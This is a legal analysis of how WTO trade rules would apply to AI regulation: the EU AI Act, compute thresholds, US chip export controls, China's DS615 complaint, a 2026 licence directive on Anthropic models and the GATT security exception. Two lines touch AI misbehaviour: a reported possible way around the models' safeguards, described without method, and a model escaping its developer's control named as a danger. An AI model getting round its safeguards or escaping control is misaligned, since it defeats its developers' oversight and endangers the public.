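Nobody has brought the EU AI Act before a panel, but several scholars have tried to predict how one would rule. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that the Act's outright bans on practices such as social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable people may conflict with both GATS and the TBT Agreement. A ban may close a market that the EU has promised to open, and it may treat one AI service worse than another that a panel would consider "like" it. Fang, in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, a Chinese study of the same bans, agrees that they may conflict with GATS but argues that an exception could excuse them in some circumstances.

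Sekine considers the Act more broadly and is more favourable to it. Keeping a system off the market under the Act may breach the EU's market access commitments, so the EU would have to rely on the general exceptions. The Act's aims fit these exceptions well, because they cover health and safety, and the protection of fundamental rights can count as public morals. Sekine calls necessity the biggest hurdle. Keeping a system off the market restricts trade severely, so the EU would have to show that doing so contributes enough to the Act's aims to justify the restriction, and that no milder alternative is available. The paper concludes that a panel could find the Act consistent with WTO rules.

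These verdicts are closer than they look, because Soprana's article focuses on the breach, while Sekine and Fang go on to consider whether it can be justified. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, saw the same pattern in trade sanctions over AI, where restrictions on imports or exports breach one duty or another so readily that the main question is whether they are justified. Sekine's conclusion that the EU could win is plausible, but whether it would win depends on evidence about particular provisions, which the paper does not try to supply.

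In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, the Korean trade official 고 (Ko, 2026) examines the Act's testing procedures. Ko starts from Article 5 of the TBT Agreement, under which a check on a product may be no stricter than an importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that the product meets its rules. This standard is harder to apply to an AI system, which may go on learning after the test, than to a product that stays the same, such as a kettle. If the EU demands a new test after every small update, it may exceed what confidence requires, but if it demands too few, the original result soon becomes unreliable. Ko also thinks that the Act's demands on training data may ask for more than is technically possible. China made that complaint in the WTO's TBT Committee in 2022, when the draft required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". The final Act requires this only "to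 the best extent possible". China's question in the committee may have contributed to the change, though other critics had complained as well.

Ko sees a mismatch between modern AI and rules that negotiators wrote for fixed, physical products, and wants the rules rewritten. The mismatch seems real, but it does not make the Act unlawful. The testing procedures apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or policing, while a separate part of the Act governs the release of frontier models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A breach can cost 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. These duties have attracted less legal analysis than the bans, and they look easier to defend because they keep a model off the market only if the developer refuses to comply.

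The more doubtful part of Sekine's argument is the assumption that the Act does not discriminate because its text treats European and foreign developers alike. Sekine acknowledges only in a footnote that a rule can be neutral on its face and discriminatory in practice. That possibility needs fuller discussion for frontier AI, where a few large developers in two countries would bear most of the burden.

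### A threshold that catches only foreign firms

In an invented example, a country requires a six-month independent evaluation before anyone may sell access to a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. (The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>.) Six developers sell AI assistants there. Four large foreign developers are above the threshold and have 75 per cent of the market. A smaller foreign developer has 5 per cent, and the only domestic one has 20 per cent. These two each trained their model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so neither needs an evaluation. The law does not mention nationality, yet it covers about 94 per cent of foreign sales and no domestic sales. The country has promised both market access and national treatment for data processing.

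A market access claim would fail, because any number of developers may sell once they pass the evaluation. National treatment under Article XVII of GATS is the more serious problem. The duty applies only between "like" services and suppliers, but a rule that treats foreign and domestic firms identically still breaches it if the rule changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic firms.

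Whether two services are alike depends mainly on whether they compete. The country would first argue that the services are not alike because a larger model is more dangerous. In *EC – Asbestos* the health risk counted because it affected what buyers wanted, but the buyer of an AI assistant bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon, so that risk hardly influences the purchase. If customers switch between the domestic assistant and the foreign ones, a panel would probably find them alike. A six-month delay then looks like less favourable treatment, especially if developers replace their models every few months.

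The country would argue that it was regulating size, not origin. In a 2016 case about Argentine financial rules, the Appellate Body held that under GATS such reasons should be considered under the exceptions. The TBT Agreement allows them to be considered earlier, in the test for discrimination itself. For a machine containing AI, the country could argue under Article 2.1 that the harm to imports came entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States made this argument in 2012 to defend a ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia. It lost because it still allowed the sale of menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American and attracted young smokers in the same way.

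Whichever agreement applies, the result would depend on what the domestic model can do. If it cannot give dangerous help and the larger models can, the threshold tracks the danger, and the country has a good defence under the exception for life and health. If efficient training has made the domestic model just as dangerous, the country is ignoring the same risk from its own developer. The complainant could then propose, as an alternative, that the country test every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations for dangerous capabilities and hold back for six months only those that have them. This would catch more of the dangerous models and spare large harmless ones. The country would have to show that it could not afford the extra tests or that the tests do not work.

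The drafting history would matter under the opening clause. Suppose the first draft set the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the ministry doubled it after the domestic developer complained. A panel would struggle to believe that safety explained the change. Legislatures do leave such records. Sekine, for example, attributes the softening of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models to France, Germany and Italy, which worried about the effect on European developers. This is weak evidence of discrimination, since the softer duties benefit American developers too. The EU also has a safeguard that the imaginary country lacks. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, so an efficient European model could still be covered.

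If the country lost, it could comply by going back to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would make its own developer wait six months like everyone else. The United States could likewise have complied with the *Gambling* ruling by ending remote betting on horses. A foreign laboratory that persuades its government to bring such a case may still face the same evaluation after years of litigation, although its competitor would then face it too.

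## Export controls on chips and models

WTO law gives foreign customers cut off by an export control much more help with goods than with services. GATT forbids most restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licences, but GATS has no such rule. The United States exports AI chips as goods and supplies its most capable models as hosted services, so a country that loses access to both has a far better case over the chips.

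### What GATT requires of an exporter

Article XI:1 of GATT forbids a member to restrict exports to another member, "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". The exceptions in Article XI:2 cover matters such as food shortages and commodity grading, but not security. The ban doesn't cover export taxes, so most members could lawfully tax chip exports heavily enough to end foreign sales. China gave up the right to tax most exports when it joined the WTO, and the US Constitution prohibits Congress from taxing any.

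An export licence restricts trade if officials can delay or refuse it, but not if they grant it automatically to every applicant. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 a WTO panel held, in a dispute over Indian import rules, that a discretionary licence is inherently a restriction because officials may refuse it. A complainant therefore does not have to count refusals. A US licence requirement for shipping chips to Brazil would be a restriction even if officials approved 98 of every 100 applications.

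Article I:1 applies the most-favoured-nation rule to "all rules and formalities" connected with exportation. If a member gives an advantage to a product bound for one country, it must give the same advantage to a like product bound for any other member. Under the US rule of November 2026, a chip going to Brazil may need a licence when an identical chip going to a country not on the list does not. The advantage is not needing a licence. The United States could reply that it exempts only countries it trusts to keep chips away from its adversaries, but such a condition is hard to reconcile with Article I, which requires members to extend advantages "unconditionally".

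The November rule exempts qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence while a Brazilian competitor in the same city waited for one. Brazil could not challenge this difference under Article I, which compares destinations, because both shipments go to Brazil. It would have to rely on Article XI, which requires no comparison.

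### China's complaint, 2022 to 2026

China made both arguments on 12 December 2022, when it requested consultations with the United States in WTO case DS615. China mainly challenged the US chip rule of October 2022. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, the rule restricted China's direct access to the most advanced American chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. It also cut off indirect access through foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology.

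*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) is the fullest legal study of the case. China pointed out that the US control list had about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international control regimes, and accused the United States of restricting civilian goods to preserve its technological lead. China relied on GATT, GATS, and the WTO agreements on investment measures (TRIMs) and intellectual property (TRIPS).

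| Provision | What China alleges | Main difficulty for China |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Exports to China face worse rules and formalities than exports to other members | No ruling has applied the article to security controls |
| GATT Article XI:1 | The licences restrict exports to China | The security exception |
| GATT Article X:1 | The United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the rule | The duty to publish covers only measures "of general application" |
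| GATT Article X:3 | The United States does not administer its rules uniformly, impartially and reasonably | China needs evidence about how officials decide |
| TRIMs Article 2 | The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI | The claim adds little to the one under Article XI |
| TRIPS Article 28 | The controls stop patent owners from transferring or licensing patents | A patent is a public document, so licensing it need not transfer any controlled technology |
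| GATS Article VI | The United States administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers unfairly and offers no proper review | The claim concerns procedure only |

The first two claims matter most. China can challenge the rules themselves without identifying a blocked sale, because GATT protects the conditions of competition as well as actual trade. China's services claim is much narrower. China alleged only that the United States had to be fair in administering its limits on American engineers working for Chinese chipmakers, not that it had to allow the work.

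China revised its request in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025 as the American rules expanded. The last revision strengthened the discrimination claim. China had earlier described a presumption of denial for exports to China, and it now alleged that American officials presumed approval for exports to other countries. It also objected that companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they operated.

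The United States gave largely the same response throughout China's WTO dispute over chip export controls. The Sun's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* reports that in December 2022 a US official called the WTO "not the appropriate forum" for national security. A month later the United States agreed to consultations but maintained that national security matters were political and that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve them. Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, repeated this position and cited the security exceptions in GATT, GATS and TRIPS in a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the talks. The United States refused a similar Russian request because of the invasion of Ukraine, and added that Russia's trade interest was not well founded.

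China also tried the mildest form of constraint. In April 2023 it asked a regular WTO meeting to examine the chip controls of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and said the three countries should report their plans and measures to the WTO, according to ThePrint's *China urges WTO to examine US-led chip export curbs*.

China has apparently never asked for a panel, almost four years after the first request. Jaffe writes that the dispute has not reached one, and USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending. When the United States tightened its rules again in 2026, China's commerce ministry called the controls discriminatory and urged Washington to correct them. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports this response but does not mention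 the WTO case.

China has had little to gain from a panel in DS615, because the United States could block a final ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. A ruling may also have harmed China, which uses export controls itself. In December 2024, after another round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The following year the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist, and in return China eased some of its controls on minerals. A panel that condemned discretionary export licences would have given other countries an argument against the controls China had used to win that suspension.

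### Three precedents

Jaffe concludes that the breach and the defence are both close calls. One of his main reasons for doubting the breach is that no GATT or WTO body has decided whether export controls adopted for security reasons breach Article I or Article XI.

In 1949, in the fourth dispute in GATT's history, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was licensing exports to some European countries but not to others. It relied on Article I and Article XIII, which forbids a member to restrict exports to one country unless it similarly restricts exports of the like product to all. The United States replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for restrictions imposed for security reasons. It also invoked the security exception, which Czechoslovakia wanted to confine to war material. Czechoslovakia warned that practically everything would qualify for the exception if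 "war potential" were enough.

The member governments decided the case themselves by vote, without a panel. The Canadian chairman had rejected a proposal to ask whether the controls complied with Article I and instead put the case to them as one about exceptions. Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to 1 and cast the only vote in its own favour. The result is good evidence of how governments viewed the security exception at the start of the Cold War, but poor evidence of whether the controls breached Article I. Cuba's delegate thought the Article I question needed no answer because the security exception overrode that article, a position that assumes there might be a breach.

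The second precedent ended without a ruling. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide, resist polymers and hydrogen fluoride, which manufacturers use to make displays and chips. Korea claimed that Japan had breached Article I by ending "bulk licences" for Korea alone, and Article XI by restricting exports through licences. Korea went further than China has by asking for a panel in 2020, as antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* records. It withdrew the complaint in March 2023, as the two governments were repairing relations and Japan was easing the controls. The case shows little more than that Korea's lawyers thought Article XI applied to security licences, since complainants plead whatever might help them.

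In *China – Rare Earths*, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. These materials have military uses, but China defended its quotas as conservation measures rather than security measures. It lost the case in 2014 and dropped the quotas and duties in 2015. WTO law can therefore make a powerful country lift restrictions on exports of a strategic material, at least if that country does not plead security.

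### Is the breach really a close call?

Jaffe draws a different lesson from *Rare Earths*. The complainants did not invoke Article I, which suggests to him that governments do not consider it a suitable way to challenge export controls. A simpler explanation is that they had nothing to gain from Article I, because China's duties and quotas applied to every foreign destination and favoured none. They objected that Chinese manufacturers got the materials on better terms than foreign ones. China says the American chip rules, by contrast, favour other destinations over China.

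Jaffe suggests that "export licences" in Article XI may mean only the licences that governments use to share out a quota. He notes that the complainants in *Rare Earths* challenged some of China's conditions for exporters, such as a record of past exports and minimum capital, under its terms of accession to the WTO rather than under Article XI. But China had specifically promised in those terms to let enterprises trade freely, so the complainants had a more direct claim there. Jaffe's narrow reading also conflicts with the article's wording, which lists quotas and licences separately, and with the 1988 semiconductor case, in which the panel found that licensing delay was itself a restriction, even without a quota.

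WTO practice also favours the broader reading, as Jaffe acknowledges. Since 2012 members have had to notify all their quantitative restrictions and name a WTO provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide to Article XI gives restrictions on nuclear material and weapons as examples, and lists the security exception among the possible justifications. Security controls would not need a justification if they fell outside Article XI. Jaffe knows of no US notification of the chip controls, but failing to notify a restriction does not make it lawful.

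His best argument comes from an earlier dispute over Chinese exports of raw materials. The panel there said that a licence is consistent with Article XI if it carries out a restriction that another provision allows and adds no restriction of its own. If the security exception protects the chip controls, the United States might therefore avoid a finding of breach altogether. But it would still have to establish the exception, which would be no easier at this earlier stage of the analysis. The Appellate Body also declared the panel's findings on licensing moot on a procedural ground, so they carry little weight.

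A breach of Article XI therefore looks likely, and a breach of Article I nearly as likely, so the case would depend almost entirely on the security exception. Some invented odds, which leave aside whether the United States would comply, show how this improves China's prospects. If a breach and a successful defence were each 50 per cent likely, China would have a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the breach were 95 per cent likely and the odds of the defence stayed the same, China's chance would be about 48 per cent. Jaffe rates the defence's success as somewhere between likely and a close call. He thinks the United States would do better to argue that China's military wants the chips than that relations with China have reached an emergency.

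### The model access licence of June 2026

In a letter of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence to export, re-export or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Officials had learned of a possible way around the models' safeguards and feared that hostile users would exploit it for cyberattacks. Anthropic regarded the weaknesses as minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

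The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. Unlike earlier letters, which had named particular buyers, this one covered every foreigner.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal bases. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second basis does not fit the letter well, because a concern about military intelligence services in a few countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a civilian in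 Canada.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export under American law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. The government could reply that a rival might copy much of a model's ability by training its own system on a huge number of answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because, under the same regulations, it is not an export to show a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded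 its powers.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or a contractual remedy.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

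### What the directive could have breached

Suppose a Brazilian hospital group wants to read scans with AI. It could buy 500 advanced chips and run a model itself, or buy 500 subscriptions to a model hosted in Virginia. If the United States refused to license the chips, Brazil could challenge the refusal under Articles I and XI of GATT, but neither article would apply to a refusal to license the subscriptions, because no good crosses the border. This reasoning would not cover model weights shipped on a drive, but Reddie describes the leading American developers as keeping their weights at home and giving users abroad only access to the models' capabilities.

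GATS is little help to Brazil, because the agreement's main duties protect foreign suppliers and the hospital is a customer of an American supplier. China had the same difficulty in DS615, where it brought substantive claims about goods but only a procedural claim about services.

Foreign companies that use a model to provide their own services are an important exception. Suppose a Canadian company has built contract-review software on Fable 5 and sells it to law firms in New York, where its American competitors use the same model. If a licensing rule cut off the Canadian company but not its American competitors, the United States would be treating a foreign supplier worse than domestic ones in its own market. The United States has promised national treatment for computer services, so Canada would have a real claim. The United States could answer that the company may switch to another model.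 The strength of that answer would depend on whether the alternatives are good enough for the company to keep its customers.

The June directive was a poor test of this claim because Anthropic had cut off Americans as well. From 12 to 26 June the Canadian company would have been no worse off than its competitors, even though the letter distinguished between them. The easing of 26 June came closer to discrimination because, Mayer Brown reports, it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign security company competing with one of them for American customers could have complained of worse treatment, but only for the four days before the directive ended.

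The most-favoured-nation rule would become more useful if the United States licensed some foreign countries and not others, because it applies even in sectors a member has not listed. A Brazilian company selling software to Americans could then object that its British competitor had the model. Brazil's claim would be less certain for a company selling to Argentina, since GATS has mainly been used to open the regulating country's own market. The hospital would still have no claim, because it treats Brazilian patients in Brazil and so does not trade in services.

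GATS also requires members to publish measures of general application that affect trade in services. The department did not publish the June letter, and it became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. The United States could argue that a letter to one company is not a general measure. In a 1996 dispute about underwear, a panel considering the equivalent GATT rule said that a restraint addressed to a specific company would not be general, but that one affecting an unidentified number of businesses was. The June letter was addressed to one company but affects an unidentified number of businesses. A complainant might win on this point, but the United States could comply by publishing the letter and leaving the licence in place.

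Chips therefore have much better protection than access to models. The exception for foreign service companies may matter commercially because many build products on American models, but it doesn't help ordinary users, public services or armed forces. This difference gives a government that wants to choose its foreign customers a reason to keep chips and models at home and sell remote access. Renting out computing power is also a service, so a rule that stopped a Brazilian bank from renting American chips would be open to fewer WTO claims than one that stopped it from buying them.

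No state appears to have raised the directive at the WTO. It lasted 18 days, and a complainant normally has to allow 60 days for consultations before asking for a panel. A government could still have asked about it in the WTO's services council, but the governments most affected were American allies with good reason to negotiate privately for access.

China's draft licence for large models may be a better test case for the WTO, because China would treat deploying a model overseas as an export. A Chinese developer that wanted to ship its weights to a data centre in Singapore would be sending a copy of the model itself out of China, so Singapore could challenge the licence under Article XI. That claim would be safest if the weights were shipped on a physical drive.

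## The security exception

A government that had to defend an export licence for chips before a WTO panel would rely mainly on Article XXI of GATT, the security exception. Paragraph (b) allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three classes:

- Sub-paragraph (i) covers action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived".
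- Sub-paragraph (ii), the *military supply clause*, covers action "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war". It extends to trade in other goods and materials if that trade is "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- Sub-paragraph (iii), the *emergency clause*, covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

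Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security.

Article XIV bis of GATS follows the same pattern. Its emergency clause is identical, but its military supply clause covers services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment" and does not mention arms. The TBT Agreement has no such article, so a government defending a release duty on national security grounds would probably still have to pass the necessity test.

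Article XXI gives members much more freedom than the general exceptions for morals, life and health. It has no opening clause against arbitrary discrimination, and it gives weight to the member's own view of what is necessary. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, governments rarely invoked the article for 70 years because they knew it had few safeguards. That restraint has weakened. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) cites a 2023 WTO count in which members relied on Article XXI for 108, or 15 per cent, of the quantitative restrictions they had notified.

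### The self-judging argument

The United States maintains that only the member invoking the exception may decide whether it applies. USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019) argues from the text that "nothing" in GATT prevents a member from taking "any action" that "it considers necessary". On this reading, the words "it considers" govern everything that follows, including the three classes, so a member would decide for itself both whether it faces an emergency and how to respond. USTR's *On WTO Reform* (2025) adds that a member's security interests, and whether they are essential, are subjective matters that only the member can assess for its society. A panel could only record that the member had invoked the exception.

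The United States also points to history, saying that it has held this view for more than 70 years and that many other governments said similar things when their own security measures were challenged. This is partly true. In 1961, for example, Ghana defended a boycott of Portuguese goods by saying that each government was the sole judge of what was necessary for its security. But being the sole judge of what is necessary does not make a government the sole judge of whether there is an emergency.

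Other episodes do not fit the American reading well. In 1975 Sweden restricted imports of shoes, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other governments openly doubted that this was a security measure, and Sweden lifted most of the quotas in 1977. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article that covers the Swedish case, argues that state practice does not support reading the clause as wholly self-judging.

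The drafting history supports the same reading. The South African trade law centre tralac notes that the drafters wanted to protect "real security interests" without giving every protected industry an excuse. In 1947 Australia proposed to exempt export bans that a government considered necessary for its "long-term plans" for defence. The American delegate objected that this could justify restricting almost anything. According to Svetlicinii and Su, some American officials had already warned their own side privately that every member could use a loosely worded exception, and that some would abuse it. The drafters would have had little reason to argue over how broad the three classes should be if each government could decide for itself what fell within them. The United States could answer that a government acting in good faith would still be guided by the wording, even if no court enforced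 it.

### Russia – Traffic in Transit

The first WTO panel to rule on the exception reported in 2019. After the conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction because Russia had invoked the emergency clause. The United States argued that the panel did have jurisdiction but had no legal criteria by which to judge. Jaffe sees no real distinction between the two positions.

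The panel rejected both. It reasoned that the three classes describe facts, and that the list would limit nothing if each member could apply it as it pleased. A panel must therefore decide whether there is a war or emergency and whether the member acted during it. The member decides what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but must do so in good faith.

That duty is light. The member has to describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The panel took essential security interests to mean those that concern the state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping law and order at home. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the member has to explain. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect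 those interests, but it need not be the best way or the one least harmful to trade.

An emergency, by contrast, requires substantial evidence. The panel defined it as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences qualify only if they give rise to military interests or interests in law and order. Russia met this standard easily, although it described the emergency to the panel only through a hypothetical scenario. The UN General Assembly had recognised the conflict as an armed one, and the panel treated responsibility for it as irrelevant.

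### The later rulings

Panels have since applied the same division of labour in disputes over piracy, metals and labels.

| Case | Measure | Ruling on security | What became of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Limits on transit from Ukraine | Justified | WTO members adopted it |
| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) | Barriers to Qataris hiring Saudi lawyers; refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Justified for the barriers, unjustified for the refusal | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void; the two governments ended the dispute in 2022 |
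| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022, four reports) | Tariffs on imported metals | Unjustified | The United States appealed into the void |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | A rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | Unjustified | The United States appealed into the void |

In the Saudi case, the panel accepted that the break in relations with Qatar was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had a genuine interest in protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. It found that keeping Qataris from using Saudi lawyers was plausibly part of ending contact with Qatar. It did not accept that letting a Saudi broadcaster pirate sports coverage was a plausible way to fight terrorism, particularly as the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. So a government can fail the plausibility test, even though it is easy to pass.

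The United States lost its cases at an earlier step, because the panels found no emergency. In the metals cases, it argued that excess production abroad threatened industries its military needed. The panels held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that general concerns about military supply did not meet that standard. In *Origin Marking*, the United States relied on China's treatment of human rights and autonomy in Hong Kong. The panel accepted that an emergency need not be military, but it required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations and did not find one.

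Panels have also changed the order in which they consider the issues. The 2019 panel began with the exception, whereas the later panels first decided whether the measure breached the rules. If a panel followed the later practice in a chip case, it could find that the United States' licences breach GATT even if it then accepted the security defence.

The United States has not accepted any of the rulings against it. WTO members have adopted only one of these reports, the one in which the defence succeeded. A future panel would not have to follow the unadopted reports, but they are the best guide to how it would reason.

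### Chips and military supply

No panel has applied the military supply clause. Jaffe prefers it to the emergency clause for defending the chip controls because it applies in peacetime and does not require a grave situation.

An AI chip designed for commercial data centres is probably not an "implement of war", a phrase that a 1925 Geneva convention cited by Svetlicinii and Su reserved for items designed and intended exclusively for warfare. The chip would have to fall under "other goods", for which the purpose of the trade is decisive. Svetlicinii and Su call this the *purpose test*. The government has to show that the trade serves to supply a military, directly or indirectly, and not only that a military could use the chip. It also has to show that it had reason to believe the trade served this purpose when it imposed the restriction.

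The word "indirectly" is broad. In 1947 the Australian delegate asked about iron ore that would go to ordinary smelters before reaching a foreign military. The American delegate answered that the clause would apply if the exporting member was satisfied that the purpose was to supply a military "immediately or ultimately". The question is harder when chips are rented. If a data centre in Malaysia rents computing power to the Chinese military, the chips stay in Malaysia and the military receives only the results of the computation. A panel could still reasonably call this indirect supply, because the clause does not require the goods themselves to reach the military.

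Suppose companies want to send 1,000 shipments of chips to Malaysia in a year. American officials believe that about 30 will end up serving the Chinese military but cannot tell which without checking the buyers. Refusing those 30 would satisfy the purpose test. Requiring a licence for all 1,000 would be fairly easy to defend, since officials need the applications to find the 30. Refusing all 1,000 would be much harder to defend, because the other 970 have nothing to do with any military. Svetlicinii and Su make a similar distinction between putting a product on a control list, which requires evidence of possible military use, and refusing a particular shipment, which requires evidence about its destination.

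For sales to China, the United States would argue that it means little to distinguish civilian from military buyers. China's policy of military–civil fusion encourages private companies to supply the armed forces, and Jaffe cites reporting from 2024 that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. These facts support refusing chips to companies with military customers. They give weaker support for refusing chips to every Chinese company, because almost any advanced industry strengthens a country's military in the long run, and the negotiators of 1947 refused to extend the exception that far.

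Evidence may matter more than interpretation. The United States could use paragraph (a) to withhold its intelligence about buyers, and earlier panels worked largely from public information. Svetlicinii and Su fear that a panel would then settle for proof that a chip *could* have military uses. AI chips would always pass that test, but so would many other products. To keep the purpose test meaningful, a panel could at least ask the United States to explain how its officials check buyers and why they refuse some of them, which it could do without naming a source. The US defence would then be strong for refusing sales to buyers with known military links, arguable for China as a whole, and weak for a Brazilian hospital.

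### Models and military supply

The same reasoning applies to model weights if they count as goods, and to hosted models under the equivalent clause in GATS. A government could refuse to let a foreign defence ministry or its contractors use a model. The model access licence of June 2026 went much further because it covered every foreigner and was meant to prevent cyberattacks by anyone. Svetlicinii and Su consider that cybersecurity risks from AI fall outside the military supply clause unless a military uses the technology. On that reading, the clause would not cover the risk of attacks by criminal gangs, which are not military establishments.

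China's draft licence for large models has the same weakness. The commerce ministry's warning about non-state actors attacking infrastructure is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the clause. China would do better to argue that foreign militaries want its models. In the transit case, China urged the panel to exercise "extreme caution" but agreed that it could review Russia's defence, so China would have trouble claiming now that nobody may review its own defence.

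### Is strategic rivalry an emergency?

The United States and China both describe AI as vital to national power, and each fears that the other will gain a decisive military advantage from it. Under the existing rulings, this rivalry is probably not an emergency. The two countries still trade on a huge scale and make deals, including a 2025 deal that relaxed controls on both chips and minerals. If the dispute over Hong Kong was not a near-breakdown in relations, competition over technology is unlikely to be one.

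The military supply clause already permits a government to act in peacetime, provided it connects the trade to a military. Treating rivalry as an emergency would remove that requirement and excuse almost any restriction between two competing powers for as long as they compete. The best argument for doing so is that if a model could give its owner a decisive military advantage, a government that waited for a crisis before restricting chips would have waited too long. This is a good reason to act early, but a government can already do so under the military supply clause.

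A real crisis would change the result. If China blockaded Taiwan, a panel would almost certainly find that an emergency existed, and the United States could then stop all chip sales to China without tracing buyers. It could probably restrict sales to Malaysia too, because the clause does not require the emergency to involve the complaining country. The panel would then only have to decide whether the restriction was a plausible response to the emergency.

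### Dangers from the technology itself

Some of the dangers that worry governments do not depend on a rival, such as a model helping a lone terrorist make a pathogen or escaping its developer's control. Protecting the population from an epidemic may well be an essential security interest, but paragraph (b) also requires the measure to fall into one of the three classes. These dangers involve neither nuclear material nor supplying a military, and a fear of future harm is not an emergency in international relations. A government could argue that an AI disaster would quickly become an international crisis, but this argument would help only once the crisis had begun, and most AI rules are meant to prevent one.

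Suppose a government bans chip sales to laboratories in a rival country that work for that country's armed forces, and also requires all laboratories at home to hold a licence to train models. The sales ban fits the military supply clause almost perfectly, but the licence requirement does not, because it restricts what domestic firms do with their own machines and has no connection with supplying a military. If the government refused licences only to laboratories owned by the rival's military contractors, it might invoke the GATS security exception for those refusals, but not for the requirement as a whole.

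A training licence applied equally to everyone breaches few trade rules, so it would seldom need an exception. A government that restricts exports of a model for safety reasons is more likely to breach them. It could invoke the general exception for life and health, but would then have to explain why the model was too dangerous for people abroad and safe enough for its own citizens. It might answer that its police can catch offenders at home but cannot reach them abroad. A complainant would reply that many foreign police forces are competent and that the government could exempt their countries.

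A government could also invoke paragraph (c) for restrictions aimed at biological weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to control materials and technology that could help anyone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some scholars have suggested that Japan could have used it to defend its controls on chemicals for South Korea. A government could make the same argument for restricting a model that gives detailed help with pathogens. Because paragraph (c) lacks the words "it considers", a panel would decide for itself whether the resolution required the restriction. The argument would not extend to a model whose only danger was that it might escape control.

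### Attempts to settle the meaning

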